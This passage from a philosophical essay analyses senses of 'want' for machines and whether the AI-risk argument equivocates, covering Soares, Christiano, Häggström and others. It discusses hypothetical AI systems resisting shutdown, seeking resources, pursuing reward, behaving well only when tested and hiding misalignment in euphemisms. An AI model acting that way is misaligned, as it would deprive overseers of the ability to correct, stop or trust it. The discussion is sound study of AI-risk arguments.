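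Taylor's stopped clock is a counterexample to the clause about a final condition but not to the one about feedback, because if someone moves its hands to three, they stay there. The weighted wheel is harder to exclude, because it swings back when someone turns it, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. To exclude the wheel, the definition must require that the object supply its own energy, a requirement relaxed in the reply to Taylor. The definition that survives Taylor's objections is therefore narrower than the original. It covers only active systems that respond to the gap between their state and a target, and close that gap after several kinds of disturbance. Many household appliances still meet this definition, so anyone who claims only that AI systems will want things in this sense has claimed very little.

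Feedback also requires a signal from the goal, which is impossible when the goal doesn't exist. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry noticed in 1918 that a creature can hunt for a pin when there is no pin to find. Similarly, a language model can spend an hour looking for a bug in a program that has none. Its search must then count as a search for a bug either because of something inside the model or because that is how observers can best make sense of its behavior.

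### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can predict its behaviour well by taking the intentional stance, and that having them amounts to nothing more. Taking this stance means assuming that the system has certain beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what a rational agent with them would do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes him as writing in 1981 that a system whose behaviour can be predicted well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The general view is known as interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) illustrates it by noting that attributing beliefs and desires to people explains what they do, while attributing them to apples adds nothing to an explanation of what apples do.

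A fair test compares the stance with a physical description of about the same length. A description of the thermostat's wiring predicts everything the stance does, and predicts better when something breaks. If the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running, whereas a rational agent who had heated a house for two days with no change in the reading would start to doubt the thermometer. The stance is little more useful for the missile. One can predict that the missile will chase a flare because it "thinks" the flare is an engine, but "it turns toward the hottest thing in view" gives the same prediction.

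The stance starts to be useful with a chess engine. Nobody could predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by tracing signals through its circuits, but anyone who plays chess could predict that it would take an undefended rook. Kasparov had used this kind of reasoning to beat it in 1996, by three games to one with the rest drawn. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, also from the online supplement, reprints his account of that match. After losing the first game, he tried to avoid giving the computer "any concrete goal to calculate toward", because he had noticed that it drifted when it couldn't win material, attack the king or serve some other priority.

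*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* bases its case about language models on novel reference, in which a model makes up a new name for something and uses it. Attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model explains this more easily than the details of the network do, and an interpretationist counts that as direct evidence that the model has them. Someone who isn't an interpretationist will want to know what produces the behavior, because a machine that looked up every response in an unimaginably large table could be just as predictable without containing anything that resembled a goal.

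### Search over plans

According to *The Road to Wanting*, a thermostat doesn't predict the probable consequences of switching the heater on, search through possible actions for one whose consequences it prefers, or learn from what happens. Prediction and search together give a third sense of "want", in which a system uses an internal model of its surroundings to predict the results of possible actions, scores those results, and takes the action whose result scored best.

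Checking for this requires looking inside the machine, or changing only the scoring rule and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. Watching from outside can mislead. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1915 on a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and then comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. Someone who had watched her only once would have thought she was taking sensible precautions for her young. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, but she too may only have been following a more elaborate rule about when to skip a step.

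The thermostat fails this test, and so does an ordinary homing missile, which calculates a correction from its latest reading without comparing alternatives. A language model in a scaffold may pass or fail, depending on the scaffold. Some scaffolds have the model write out several plans, rate them and carry out the best, so the whole system searches even if the network inside it does not. Others store the goal as a sentence and attach no score to it. *AI Wellbeing*, for example, describes a simulated character, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Characters of this kind consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new.

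### Deep Blue and the overturned board

A chess engine is a clear example of search. Deep Blue looked ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, then scored the position at the end of each line with a fairly simple rule. It worked backwards from these scores, assuming that it would always pick the move leading to the highest score and that its opponent would pick the one leading to the lowest. It then played the move with the highest resulting value, which gave it the best outcome it could secure against any reply.

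Deep Blue's search and scoring rule were enough to produce moves that people found inspired. In the first game of the 1996 match, Deep Blue offered a pawn that Kasparov could easily capture, and he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had believed that a computer couldn't see the long-term effects of broken pawn formations. The scoring rule had no learned feel for these effects, but the search went deep enough for them to influence the choice of moves.

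Deep Blue played chess to win without any passion for winning. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* argues that people can be sure of this because Deep Blue was an older kind of program whose makers understood its code in every detail, and nothing in that code gave it enjoyment of chess or a wish to prove itself. A rising human player who suddenly lost these feelings would be crippled, because human players depend on them in a way Deep Blue never did. The example shows that a system can pursue an outcome relentlessly, and beat the best human at it, without longing for anything. It doesn't show that every kind of competence is possible without feeling.

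If someone overturns the board when the engine is about to win, the engine does nothing, because it only takes in and gives out moves, and overturning the board is not a move. It resumes its attack only if the operator enters the old position again.

The engine did want to win in the search sense. During the game it passed every test, and found its way back toward checkmate whatever the opponent tried. The overturned board shows that this goal doesn't extend beyond the game. The engine's model contains only the sixty-four squares, the pieces and the rules, so none of the plans it compares could guard against an angry opponent or the loss of its table or power. Within the game, it behaves much as one would expect from the instrumental convergence thesis. It keeps its queen and gathers material because these help in most of the lines that end in victory (and partly because programmers usually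 write the value of the pieces into the scoring rule), and it gives the queen up when that wins.

Omohundro's chess robot, which blocks attempts to unplug it, searches in the same sense that Deep Blue did. It resists because its model includes the possibility of being unplugged, not because it wants to win any more than Deep Blue did. This counts against any proponent of the danger arguments who thinks that pursuing a goal is enough by itself to make a machine protect itself.

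It is also easy to credit a machine with the purposes of the people around it. *The Road to Wanting* notes that the engineers who built Deep Blue wanted scientific fame and promotion inside IBM, while the program steered the chess game. The program, rather than the engineers, searched the tree of moves, and it had no stake in their promotion.

### Belief and desire as roles

According to functionalism, a leading view in the philosophy of mind, a state is a desire because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it does in combination with other states. A person who wants tea and believes the kettle is in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. If they believed the kettle was somewhere else, they would go there instead, and if they wanted something that didn't require a kettle, the belief wouldn't affect what they did. The test is to vary either the desire or the belief, hold the other fixed,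 and see whether the actions change as they should. Human desires also compete with one another, direct attention, and persist for months until there is a chance to act on them.

After Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had not offered his own account of purpose, he explained purposeful behaviour in terms of belief and desire. He used both words broadly. In his usage, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about it.

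On this view, wanting comes in degrees. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett supposed that the concepts of belief and desire must tail off somehow, applying strongly to humans and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and so on down to animals that have only weaker analogues. The series can continue to machines. A thermostat's dial setting plays the part of a desire and the bend in its metal strip plays the part of a belief, but there is only one of each and they combine in only one way. Nearly the same is true of the missile. The concepts apply more strongly to a chess engine. If a programmer replaces its scoring rule with one that rewards losing pieces, it will use the same search and the same knowledge of the rules to lose them. But its desires concern only chess.

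The language model in a scaffold comes closest to the human pattern. *AI Wellbeing* proposes that the best candidates for such an agent's beliefs are sentences in its stored memory. Someone could edit the party's date in that memory and see whether the invitations change, or edit the goal and see whether the agent uses the same facts for a new purpose.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions set by each of the main theories of representation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot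 plausibly have those intentions. But their argument is about the intention to mean something, which Deep Blue did not need in order to beat Kasparov.

### Felt desire

In the strongest sense, wanting is a conscious experience, such as craving or longing. Most people probably think of this sense first, and it is the hardest to check. This kind of wanting can occur without the other kinds, and they can occur without it.

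In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan borrows the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's idea that desire has three faces: a disposition to act, a disposition to feel pleasure, and a disposition to treat something as a reward. These usually occur together, but experiments can separate them. In a 1991 study, hospitalized heroin addicts pressed a lever three thousand times within forty-five minutes to keep receiving a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless, but they would not do so for salt water. In another experiment, electrical stimulation made rats eat without the tongue movements and paw-licking that accompany pleasure in rats. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge describes such animals as wanting the food without liking it.

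These results show that pursuit can occur without pleasure, but not that it can occur without experience, since an addict may crave a drug intensely without enjoying it. Deep Blue is better evidence of pursuit without experience. The philosopher Galen Strawson describes experience without pursuit in a thought experiment that Tan also uses. His Weather Watchers cannot move or act, but they hope for sun and despair at clouds, so they have felt desires and pose no danger. A creature can therefore have felt desires without steering anything, which means the thickest sense of "want" doesn't include the thinner ones.

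Tan concludes that reward is the essential face of desire. On this theory, desiring something means being built so that representing it as achieved produces a learning signal. A program that learns by trial and error could meet that condition without being conscious. But the theory is awkward for the danger argument, because if engineers stop such a program from learning, it produces no more learning signals and so seems to lose its desires, even though it would go on playing to win exactly as before.

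Few people would credit a thermostat or a missile with felt desire. There is no accepted test for it in language models, and the models' own reports are weak evidence because they learned to write from people who have feelings. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary usage gives some basis, open to correction, for attributing beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these in undemanding terms. It recommends much more caution about attributing consciousness. Some thinkers hold that only a living body can want anything.

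| Sense of "want" | Thermostat | Homing missile | Chess engine | Language model in a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the opponent's moves | Yes, when results come back to it |
| Intentional stance | Adds nothing to the wiring | Adds little | Yes | Yes, for an interpretationist |
| Search ranked by a score | No | No | Yes | Depends on the scaffold |
| Belief-and-desire role | A trace | A trace | Yes, but only about chess | Largely, though disputed |
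| Felt desire | No | No | No | No accepted test |

### Breadth, horizon and self-model

Two systems, such as Deep Blue and Omohundro's robot, can want something in the same sense and still differ enormously in what they will do to get it. At least three dimensions of this difference matter.

One way systems differ is in the range of situations in which they keep steering toward their targets. *The Road to Wanting* compares a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. Both reach the destination on an ordinary day, but only the second can cope with a closed road. A thermostat copes with cold weather, open windows and a crowd of guests, but not with a broken thermometer. A missile handles evasive turns. A chess engine handles any legal position, and although there are vastly many of these, they are all situations of a single kind. A language model can take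 on anything that people can put into words or that its tools can reach, although it may cope badly with much of it. Observers can measure breadth by counting the kinds of obstacle from which a system recovers.

Another is the length of the horizon, meaning how far in the future a consequence can be and still affect what the system does now. This is different from how long the system runs. A thermostat may run for thirty years, but it responds only to its current reading. A missile's horizon is a few seconds. A chess engine searches many moves ahead and will give up a pawn now for a better position later, but its horizon ends with the game. Accepting an early loss for a later gain is the sign of a longer horizon. In a scaffolded language model, the horizon depends on the task and on how much of the plan the scaffold preserves.

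The remaining dimension is whether the system's model of the world includes the system itself, and in particular its off switch. The missile pursues its target persistently, but its guidance takes no account of its own survival, and it destroys itself on arrival. Deep Blue also had no representation of itself. Language models were trained on a great deal of text about computers, language models and people switching them off, so they can at least describe their own situation, though this may not affect what they do. Testing whether it does would mean checking if a system's plans change when being switched off becomes a possible event, without anyone telling it to take shutdown into account.

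The third and fourth steps of the danger argument depend on all of these dimensions. A system has no reason to gather resources beyond its task unless it can use them in many situations and its goal extends far enough ahead for them to be useful. It cannot protect itself unless it represents itself as something people could stop. A system could score high on every dimension without feeling anything, while the Weather Watchers would score near zero on breadth even though they feel a great deal.

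### Is it only a metaphor?

The claim that a machine wants something can be literally true in more than one sense of "want". Whether a thermostat corrects for an open window is a matter of fact, and so is whether a chess engine ranks its moves by a score. Someone who defines "want" by either of these and then says that the machine wants something is speaking literally. The physicist's remark that a falling rock "wants" to reach the centre of the Earth is a metaphor, because the rock fails every test above. People often frame the dispute as whether machines want things literally or only metaphorically, but this assumes that "want" has one literal sense, presumably the felt one. It is more useful to ask which sense a speaker intends and whether the claim is true in that sense.

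In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that language models have what he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that desires it. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for quasi-desire. He notes that most philosophers think real belief takes more than being interpretable in the right way, and he leaves open whether language models have real beliefs and desires. In the abstract for a May 2026 talk, he describes them as "at least quasi-agents".

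The prefix "quasi-" lets people discuss what a model will do without first settling whether it has a mind. But it could also introduce another equivocation if people switched from using "quasi-desire" to mean "a desire, real or not" to using it to mean "not a real desire". Chalmers's definition supports only the first meaning.

Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-desires. A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has a quasi-desire to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the concept applies too easily to be of much use, because even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon adds that a language model's quasi-beliefs can reverse as soon as someone tells it to play a villain, and he prefers to describe AI systems as predicting and steering.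 Chalmers responds to worries about instability by arguing that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to interpret a system as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

The low bar for having quasi-desires matters less than Congdon suggests, as long as nobody draws an alarming conclusion from the word alone. A Roomba and Omohundro's robot both have quasi-desires, but they differ in breadth, horizon and self-model. The point about villains is more serious for the danger argument, because the first step of that argument requires goals that a system pursues across many situations. Researchers can measure how stable the goals of present systems are.

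Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-desire. He rejects the model itself, because a set of numbers does nothing until hardware runs it. He rejects any particular piece of hardware, because one conversation may move among many machines that are also serving other users. He settles on what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps in which each step inherits the conversation's history from the one before. On this account, the thing that wants to finish a task lasts only as long as the conversation. But a scaffold with a memory can pass a goal from one thread to the next, and training can leave the same leaning in every thread. Congdon's example is the support for animal welfare that Anthropic's Claude models show fairly consistently. A goal could then persist across many situations even though each thread that had it was short-lived.

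## Where could the argument change the meaning of "want"?

The most precise version of the charge comes from within AI safety research. In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the ability to complete long tasks and a certain kind of wanting are nearly the same thing. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that arguments for danger based on this kind of wanting get most of their force "from equivocating between definitions of want". Both researchers take the danger seriously, and neither of the disputed definitions involves feelings.

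### Soares on long tasks

Soares was replying to people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and who asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-seeking AI would change their minds. He pointed out that the models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects or a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. He claimed that these two shortcomings were more or less a single fact. Anyone who pictured AI mastering long tasks without coming to want things was therefore picturing a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. (AI systems have since become far better at long tasks, so evidence can now bear on the claim.)

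His reason was that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan a long task completely in advance. In an earlier comment he gave the example of biological research, where planning for every possible result of every experiment would require an enormous branching tree of instructions. Whatever finishes the work must instead notice when a plan has failed, understand why, and find another route to the same end. A system that switched to a new end at each setback would seldom reach its original one.

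Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. In an illustration he borrowed from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to say it does. Soares treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree and says even a chess program has some of it.

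He then made a second claim, for which he admitted offering even less argument. A system that is good at long tasks must pursue some target, but it need not be the one that people trained it to pursue or asked for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. These wants produced plenty of descendants for most of human history, until people invented birth control. Soares expected an AI system's targets to be a similar mix of things that had accompanied success in training. By the time people noticed, they would have built a machine that excels at removing any wrench thrown into its plans, and anyone who tried to shut it down would be "just another wrench" for it to remove.

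### The argument in four lines

Christiano objected to the way two ideas combine in this line of thought. One is a definition, on which a system that completes a long task must have wanted to complete it. The other is a prediction that an AI system that wants something will undermine people's tests and safety measures. Written out, the argument has four lines:

1. AI systems that succeed at long tasks steer past obstacles toward their targets.
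2. So they want their targets.
3. Whatever wants something will undermine tests and safeguards that stand in its way.
4. So AI systems that succeed at long tasks will undermine tests and safeguards that stand in their way.

Testing for equivocation means checking whether "want" has two senses in the argument, whether each line is true in only one of them, and whether any single sense would make all the lines true.

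The word "want" does have two senses. Line 2 uses the behaviourist sense, in which it only restates line 1. Christiano argued that line 3 needs more than that. If an AI system wants something only in the sense that it proposes good, adaptable strategies for whatever people ask of it, then it is retargetable, meaning that people can change what it wants by asking for something else. The case for danger depends on a persistent goal, which a system keeps steering toward across different prompts and situations, and which its operators cannot simply reset.

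Lines 2 and 3 are also each plausible in only one sense of "want". Line 3 is believable if wanting means having a persistent goal, because a system with such a goal has a reason to get around a safeguard that would block it. But in that sense, line 2 means that every system that is good at long tasks has a goal its operators can't reset, and line 1 doesn't support that. If both lines use the behaviourist sense, line 2 is plausible but line 3 is doubtful, because a system could overcome every difficulty in a job and still stop when its operator tells it to.

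That leaves the third condition. A defender might say that an order to stop is an obstacle, so a system that gets past obstacles will get past the order too, and the behaviourist sense of "want" works in every line. But this only moves the ambiguity to the word "obstacle". Soares writes in one place of a system that reorients "no matter what obstacle" it meets, and in another of a system that copes with a wide variety of obstacles. Taken strictly, the first wording makes line 3 nearly true by definition, but it makes line 1 false, because a bridge builder has to cope with late steel and flooded foundations but doesn't have to be able to defeat an owner who cancels the bridge. The second wording fits what long tasks require. It also fits a chess engine, which copes with every legal reply but does nothing about an overturned board, so it leaves open whether the owner is among the obstacles.

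The four-line argument therefore equivocates. Soares's essay doesn't depend on it, because his second claim provides part of the support that line 3 requires. If training leaves a system with targets that nobody chose, and the system resists attempts to change them, it will be dangerous under any definition of "want". Both conditions are claims about the results of training, and the link between long tasks and behaviourist wanting establishes neither. A system might even have the wrong target and still let people correct it.

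Christiano also called the essay "a semantic motte and bailey". That is a separate complaint, about how people defend a doctrine. The four lines are faulty even if nobody retreats to a claim that is easier to defend.

### Asking the same system for something else

Christiano suggested a way to tell the two kinds of wanting apart. If a system reliably works out which action would produce the most X, we can ask it which would produce the most Y. If it now picks actions that would produce Y, it has a general skill at working out which actions lead to which consequences, and X was only part of the question. If it keeps steering toward X, X is the system's own goal.

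Suppose a company gives a scaffolded language model six months to cut its electricity bill. The scaffold stores that target as a sentence, prompts the model for each step, carries it out and reports the result. When a supplier withdraws its cheapest tariff, the model finds another, and when the factory adds a night shift, it revises the whole plan. By Soares's definition, the system wants a lower bill. Then a manager replaces the stored sentence with an instruction to cut carbon emissions, even if the bill goes up. If the system starts buying cleaner, more expensive power just as resourcefully, it had no persistent goal of saving money.

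Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, defended Christiano's point by describing systems of this general kind, in which people write the prompts and the scaffold and understand why they work. People can also read the system's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Greenblatt compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long run and keeps assigning the next job. He claimed only that such systems might plausibly achieve long-term objectives without the kind of wanting that some arguments for AI risk require, not that all of them are safe. That is enough to show that Soares's "contradiction" is not one, though it might still be surprising if powerful systems of this kind turned out to be common.

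A thorough check would announce some changes in advance. In the example, the manager changes the sentence between one step and the next, and the model never learns that a change is coming. A system that read the manager's email on the Friday before could act before the change. Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to protect its present goals applies to the weekend between the email and the change.

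A system could also follow both instructions as a means to something else. If it had learned in training to do whatever earns a high score, it would cut the bill when told to cut the bill and cut emissions when told to cut emissions, while its real goal stayed the same. Christiano thought this was a serious possibility. He expected more powerful AI systems to be more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, and he thought a system that earns high reward in many different settings was particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly goes with it. To detect such a goal, the tester needs cases in which following the instruction and earning the score require different actions. Even then, a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Christiano therefore listed people's inability to test what an AI system wants, and their inability to control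 it, among the things that arguments about AI risk rely on.

Not all human wants persist either. One participant in the discussion compared many of them to a pie business that opens when apple pies are profitable and closes without a struggle when they aren't. Another answered that the owner's wishes for money, for status and to provide for a family do persist, and that the pies were only a means to them. Both may be right, so seeing a system drop one goal doesn't settle whether it has another that persists.

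### What the defenders replied

Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, thought that Christiano and Greenblatt had misread the essay. In tying success at long tasks to wanting, Soares had not claimed that the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo granted that a system that wants whatever people prompt it to want would be very safe, but said it "would still count as wanting things". He proposed first establishing the connection between success at long tasks and wanting, and then arguing about whether people will be able to see and choose what future systems want.

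This reply clears Soares's first claim of equivocation but makes the claim much less interesting. Christiano observed that nobody disputes that a language model can suggest ways to reach a target and adjust them when something goes wrong. The people Soares was answering had presumably seen models do this and still said that the models didn't want much, so they must have meant something more by "want". If Soares uses the word only in the behaviourist sense, he is answering a question they weren't asking. Someone else in the discussion suggested that it would be simpler to show people AI agents achieving goals, say that these agents already want things, and warn that they will become frightening if they grow more competent and their goals conflict with human ones. Kokotajlo said he already gave almost exactly that pitch. The pitch is honest because it states the conflict with human goals as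 a separate condition.

Another defence concerns what does the wanting. The language model alone may only map text to text and have no preferences about the outside world, while the system that combines the model with the stored target, the tools and the loop may relentlessly pursue an outcome. A participant in the discussion gave the example of a calculator, which is still a mere tool when somebody builds it into a larger machine, even if that machine is far more than a tool. The participant added that as problems get harder, people will have reason to leave more and more of the work of removing obstacles to the system as a whole. A dangerous agent could then emerge even if nobody had trained a network with goals of its own.

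That is a good answer to anyone who infers that a system is safe because the model inside it is bland. It is a less good answer to Christiano, because his check applies just as well to the whole system. The company's manager was resetting the scaffold, and the scaffold complied. The reply also shows that whether a system wants something in the behaviourist sense depends, oddly, on how it is connected to the world. An AI that only answers questions might design a fusion power plant, say where to buy the materials and predict every delay, while people do the building. It steers nothing, so in the behaviourist sense it wants nothing. If it also controlled the email and bank accounts, it would want a power plant in that sense, even though its internal workings would be the same.

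The most substantial reply concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The target in the company's scaffold is a sentence that anyone can read and edit, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever tendencies inside the network lead to high scores, and nobody writes those tendencies down. Greenblatt said his example would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from a lot of reinforcement learning, and less from imitating people or from human-designed scaffolds. Kokotajlo agreed, and said his own research was about what happens when systems stop reasoning openly, for example by using euphemisms for their own misalignment. Another participant predicted that people would be tempted to use reinforcement learning for the extra power, and that it would produce goals close to the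 intended ones but not the same.

By this point, defining "want" could settle very little of the disagreement. Both sides thought AI systems would be in fairly good shape if their reasoning stayed visible and their targets stayed under human control up to and beyond human-level ability. They disagreed about how likely that was, which depends on training methods, and about whether Soares's essay had given any reason to doubt it.

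### Does an explicit definition prevent the slide?

The usual way to fix an ambiguous word is to define it. In the book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky two years later, *Learning to Want* defines wanting as reliably steering toward certain outcomes, with or without feelings.

The definition does keep "want" from coming to mean felt desire. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* rejects the idea that AI systems will resent working without pay and take revenge, even though that conclusion resembles the book's own, because nobody is entitled to assume that a machine has humanlike emotions. It also rejects the opposite picture, of a machine that destroys humanity blindly, like a runaway lawn mower. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to know what people want and not care. Critics who accuse them of covertly assuming craving or malice are wrong about these passages.

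Christiano's objection still holds, because the definition covers how a system steers but not who sets its target or whether they can change it. The same page contains a prediction that AI will kill people as a side effect or stepping stone "while pursuing ends of its own". The company's electricity agent meets the definition, but its ends are the manager's. So "of its own" adds the premise that training will produce targets nobody asked for, and the case for that premise comes in the book's next chapter. Readers who wait for that case avoid the equivocation, but those who infer that an AI system has ends of its own simply because it wants things make the move Christiano described.

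The broad definition of "want" makes it easier to change the word's meaning during the argument. *The Road to Wanting* finds "wantlike" behaviour in amoebas and thermostats as well as in people, and arranges it on a scale. A spider builds its web largely by recipe. A beaver, the page speculates, can try whatever works to stop a leak in its dam, and if the first twigs are rotten, it can learn to avoid twigs that look like them. Systems higher on the scale make more use of a model of the world to predict results and search for plans, but they need not be more resistant to a change of target. Of the page's two drivers, the one who knows the street map ranks higher than the one who memorised a list of turns, but is also much easier to retarget, because a passenger can name any new address.

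In *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) accuses the book of shifting its position between chapters. He reads its third chapter as saying that AI has no wants but that people can reason about it as though it did. In his reading, the following chapters go "all in" on an AI that has preferences and acts in its own interest. He writes that treating computational systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

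A writer who has defined "want" as behaving in a certain way can fairly drop the words "as though", because a reader can check each later sentence by putting the full phrase back. "The system behaves as though it prefers not to be switched off" is as alarming as the shorter version if the behaviour includes disabling the switch. The check fails only when a sentence depends on behaviour that nobody has yet shown the system to have. Fortnow doesn't point to such a sentence, although the phrase "ends of its own" would have helped his case.

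Fortnow argues that a computer only follows instructions. He cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for working out from a program's code how its output will behave, and he fairly warns against mistaking this opacity for agency. He adds that if AI seems to pursue goals, this is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with the first half, since they also think the goals come from training. But they would still worry about a goal that operators could not reset, even if training instilled it. Being unable to tell from the code what a program will do is also no reason to think the program is safe. One of Fortnow's readers suggested that this difficulty might be a reason to take Dennett's intentional stance toward AI systems.

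Even when an argument defines "want", readers also bring their existing associations to the word. *Human wanting* (2023), an essay by an alignment researcher, describes wanting as a concept that people had before they had any theory of it, and that relies on analogy with humans and includes built-in assumptions. One of these is that people can sometimes choose what to want, or what another person will want. Applied to machines, that assumption is reassuring because it suggests that designers could simply choose what an AI system wants. The familiar word can therefore mislead people into complacency as well as alarm, and a definition protects against either only as long as readers remember it.

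### The parallel charge about "intelligence"

The method Müller and Cannon use to charge equivocation on "intelligence" would also work for "want". They label each use of the word with a small *g* for general intelligence or *i* for instrumental intelligence, which shows that the premises don't connect. Labelling "want" with *b* for behaviourist or *p* for persistent shows the same kind of gap in Christiano's four lines, because line 2 would read "want*b*" and line 3 "want*p*". However, the extra meaning affects the danger in opposite ways. Persistent goals would make a machine more dangerous, whereas Müller and Cannon argue that general intelligence would make it safer, because it could reconsider its goals.

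Müller and Cannon also anticipate an easy way to repair the argument, by saying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind. They reply that the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of the instrumental part, while a machine needs the whole to escape human control. They explain what else general intelligence involves by comparing a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Omohundro's chess robot thinks more like the general when it turns from chess moves to its power supply. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think that far beyond its task would not also ask whether the task matters. They find it arbitrary that a much stronger version of AlphaGo could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than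 me winning at Go".

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He answers the charge of equivocation by arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether some things matter more than Go, since humans can, but it might not conclude that they do. Part of intelligence is not believing false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" means something independent of the program's goal, such as breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, the program can work out which act is better and have no reason to care.

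Häggström applies the same reasoning to how a machine would reflect on its goals. Suppose a system whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips would result, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has. The exceptions are odd cases, such as one where a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the system switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The system would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

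Häggström has the stronger argument about stepping outside the task. The general who abandons a battle is still trying to win the war, so redefining the problem can be a search for means. A wider search makes a machine more dangerous without requiring it to examine its ends.

Häggström concedes that his argument could fail if there are objective moral truths, but only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could also discover them and would be moved by the discovery to act on them. He is sceptical that all of these conditions hold but gives the combination some probability, which he thinks lowers the risk without removing it.

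The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems are more valuable. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until something worthier came along. He also concedes that there is "a bit of circularity" in this answer, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending. The answer makes final goals persistent by definition, much as Soares's definition makes success at long tasks a kind of wanting. By Häggström's definition, the company's electricity agent also has a final goal, which is to do whatever the stored sentence currently says. That goal may be stable even though the manager can change the sentence.

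## Can the argument be stated without "want", "try" or "pursue"?

If the danger argument depends on a shift in the meaning of "want", it should fail when rewritten without the word. The rewrite needs a functional description, which covers what a system does and what causes it to do so, without any claim about experience. Two phrases can replace most of the disputed verbs: the system "selects actions that its model predicts will make outcome X more likely", and it "keeps doing so when conditions change".

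"Selects" and "predicts" describe the kind of search a chess engine performs, though they may look like mental words too. An engineer can check for such a search by altering the system's estimates of each action's consequences and seeing whether its choices change.

### The five steps, rewritten

1. Capable AI systems will select actions that their models predict will raise the chance of some outcome X, and will keep doing so when conditions change.
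2. Training does not reliably fix which outcome X is.
3. For most outcomes, the chance of X is higher if the system stays in operation and controls more resources.
4. So such a system will select actions that keep it in operation and add to its resources, including actions that prevent people from stopping it.
5. If the system is capable enough, people will be unable to keep those actions from working.

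Step 1 is a forecast about what people will build and what training will produce, unless one makes it true by definition, as Carlsmith does. To test it on an existing system, researchers can block the usual route to X and see whether the system finds another. The meaning of step 1 depends on which conditions can change. If they include the operators' instructions, step 1 implies that the system has a persistent goal, and the danger argument needs this stronger reading. If they don't, step 1 also covers systems that operators can retarget at will.

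Step 2 is an empirical claim about training. The most telling experiments train a system where two outcomes occur together, then test it where they don't. The philosopher David Thorstad cites one in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. An agent learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers moved it to surroundings full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad objects that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also points out that even a small error counts as missing the target. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would have the wrong X, but nobody would need to worry about it. So the argument needs evidence that training misses its target and evidence about how far it can miss.

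Step 3 is a claim about cause and effect. Given a full description of a system's surroundings and an outcome, anyone can calculate whether the system staying in operation makes that outcome more likely. It is harder to check whether this holds for "most outcomes", because that requires a way of counting outcomes. Several mathematical theorems about power-seeking are attempts to provide one.

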